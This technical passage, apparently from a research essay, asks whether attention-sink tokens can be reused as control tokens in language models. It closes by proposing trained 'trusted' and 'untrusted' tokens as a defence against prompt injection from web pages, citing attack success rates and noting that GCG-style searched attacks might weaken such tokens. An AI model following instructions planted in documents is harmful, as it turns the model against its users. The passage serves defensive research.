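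A control token can therefore make a whole text attend more to, say, the user's request than to a document, as long as the model's vectors already distinguish the two. Unlike fine-tuning, it can't change M, the rule for comparing one token's content with another's.

The effect of this on a deep model is less clear. The abstract of Petrov and colleagues' paper first called prefix tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but they changed "strictly" to "potentially" in the revised version of April 2024. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. For functions that map one sequence to another, the proof needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence's length.

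*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result even for one layer with random, untrained weights. The prompt works as a table of examples. Each prompt token stores a point and the function's value there, and attention averages the values of the points nearest to the query. Better accuracy requires some combination of more prompt tokens, larger ones or a wider model.

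These proofs don't contradict the failures in the digit tests, because the proofs let the prefix grow until it can store the function. A single control token gives every query in a head the same v, and only the weight on v can vary. The proofs also show that a suitable prefix exists, but training may not find it in a given model. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a model learned to predict flips of coins with any bias. Trained prefixes improved its predictions for a coin that could have only one of two biases, but couldn't make them optimal.

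### What carries over from sinks

Three properties of sinks are useful for a control token: every later token can attend to the first token, its position is predictable, and a model can train with a designated sink without predicting worse.

Visibility is the strongest reason to treat sinks as a precedent for a control token. Any token at the start can affect the processing of the whole text, and most tokens do attend to the sink. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of input, notes that the sink's value therefore enters nearly every token's output as a shared term, and considers whether it works as a global signal. But visibility comes from the causal mask, so a control token at the start would have it even in a model without sinks.

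Position is not a fully reliable guide to which token will be the strongest sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that it can be an end-of-sequence token later in a text. Even then, the first token kept some of its special status. In the model without gates, the training signal for its value was still 24 to 29 times as strong as for an average token. This matters only for designs in which the control token is also the sink, which it doesn't need to be.

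Step 2 of the argument holds in small models, where a learned sink token or a key bias replaced the first token as the sink and left the loss almost unchanged. The replacement isn't always complete. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a sink logit like that of gpt-oss to each head. The logit absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but in others the first token was still the main sink. The final design omits the logit, partly for this reason and partly because it made the model more complicated.

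A harmless sink is also weak evidence about how much a control token would reduce quality, because a token trained to do nothing should be harmless almost by definition. A control token has to change the model's predictions, which can also affect other behaviour. For example, answer quality was low with tokens at the end of the input. DefensiveTokens at the start are better evidence for step 3, since they lowered quality by at most 1.5 points in the four models.

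### A value near zero

The most serious difference between a sink and a control token is that a typical sink has a value close to zero. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* explains that this suits a sink because what a head takes from it should interfere as little as possible with the prediction of the next token. A control token is meant to change that prediction. The task selectors of Petrov and colleagues work through a·v, which a good sink keeps small.

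A designer can give a sink a value that isn't zero. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot policy in which every attention layer has a sink with a trained score for each head and a trained value. In an earlier version without dedicated sinks, attention went to the same few patches of the camera images in every scene. In the new version, it followed the objects and the robot's grippers. The new version also added registers and scratch tokens, so the sinks may not account for the whole change. The trained value is the same in every scene, so it isn't a setting.

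Another way around the problem is to keep the value at zero and put the setting in the key. Changing the key changes the share of attention the sink receives and how far it opens or closes each head's gate. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* found that setting one dimension of the sinks' keys to zero removed most of the attention to them. ZeroTuning shows that changing the sink's share of attention can alter a model's answers, though an operator can't easily predict in which direction.

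A token with a settable key and no value would be a direct extension of the sink, since it would only scale the output of attention heads and add nothing of its own. No one seems to have trained such a token. It is also unclear whether scaling heads up and down is enough to select a behaviour, because the token could only weaken what a head already adds.

### A first token that cannot see the text

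Because of the causal mask, the first token has the same vector whatever follows it, so that vector can't reflect that a conversation has turned to a dangerous subject or that the model has become uncertain. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* describes an experiment that swapped parts of tokens' vectors between texts, in which only the first token didn't change.

The mask is an advantage for a setting that an operator chooses, because such a setting shouldn't change by itself. DefensiveTokens work without attending to the document they protect against. The mask is a problem only if the token is supposed to respond to the text.

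A designer who wants the first token to read the prompt can lift the causal mask for that token, as BOS Summary does in one layer. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* lifts the mask for sinks, starting in the layers where they first form and continuing up to the second-to-last layer. But a token that reads the prompt takes its content from the prompt, so the operator loses some control over the setting. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* suggests a separate pathway instead of a token, because registers are still positions in the sequence and can become sinks themselves. The pathway pools information from all positions and returns it to each of them.

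The simplest solution is to insert a new control token whenever the setting changes, as with the quality markers. The new token takes up one position and affects everything after it. If a program instead changed the first token in the middle of a conversation, the cached keys and values of all later tokens would still reflect the old setting until the model processed the whole text again.

### Heads that compute their own attention

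An operator can set a control token but not how much attention it gets, because each head computes that separately for every token. Training can largely compensate by adjusting the control token until its key attracts the relevant queries, and the results for DefensiveTokens show that this can work reliably against fixed attacks. But an attacker who can search for the right words, as in GCG, may be able to produce queries or competing keys that weaken the token's effect.

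A separate sink token helps here, but it also limits the control token. Suppose a sink with a value of zero gets 0.6 of a head's attention, a control token with a value of length 4 gets 0.05, and the text gets the remaining 0.35. If the text's own output has length 1, the text contributes a vector of length 0.35 to the head's output and the control token contributes one of length 0.2. If the sink's score then rises until it gets 0.95 of the attention, both contributions shrink to an eighth of their former lengths, about 0.044 and 0.025. Switching a head off this way also suppresses the control token, so the token can only influence active heads, which is probably what a designer wants.

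### A design with separate sink and control tokens

Prompt injection makes a good test case, because a program usually knows which text comes from the user and which from a web page. Take a frozen chat model that uses BOS as its sink, and train two control tokens for it, "trusted" and "untrusted". In training, the documents contain instructions. After the "trusted" token the target answer follows them, and after the "untrusted" token it ignores them. The program would use the tokens as follows:

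1. Put BOS first, so that the model keeps its usual sink.
2. Put "trusted" before the user's request.
3. Put "untrusted" before a web page and "trusted" after it.
4. Whenever a new control token comes in, hide the older ones from the tokens that follow it, so that only one setting applies at a time.

The model writes its answer after the last "trusted" token, so it can't get the page's status from the hidden "untrusted" token. The page's own tokens have to carry that status, as the numbers after the separator carry a tag in Zhang, Khan and Papyan's averaging task.

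Measuring behaviour alone would show that the tokens work but not how. The checks that Zheng and colleagues applied to the robot policy π0.5, namely value length, contribution to the output and the effect of edits, can be adapted to this design:

| Measurement | If the design works | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions that the model follows | Many after "trusted", few after "untrusted" | Similar numbers after both |
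| Quality of answers about harmless documents | Same as without the tokens | A clear drop with either token |
| Sink rate on BOS | Unchanged | A control token becomes the sink |
| Effect at the end of a long page | As strong as at the start | Fades with distance |
| Random token with an embedding of the same size | No control | Similar control |

A token that appears near the start of every training sample can become the attention sink, so the sink rate is worth tracking. The trained tokens should also work better than an instruction written in plain text. When Chen and colleagues added a reminder not to follow instructions in the data, fixed attacks on Llama3.1-8B still succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% when they used DefensiveTokens.

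Another experiment would test the precedent directly. While the model reads a web page, the experimenter gives the "untrusted" token the keys of the "trusted" token in every layer. In a separate run, the "untrusted" token keeps its own keys but gets the values of the "trusted" token. If the model's behaviour follows the keys, the tokens work mainly by changing how much attention they take, as a sink does. If it follows the values, the tokens work by adding a vector and resemble sinks mostly in their visibility. The results of Petrov and colleagues make the second outcome more likely. Training a version with the control tokens' values fixed at zero would also test this, since any control would then have to come from attention weights alone.
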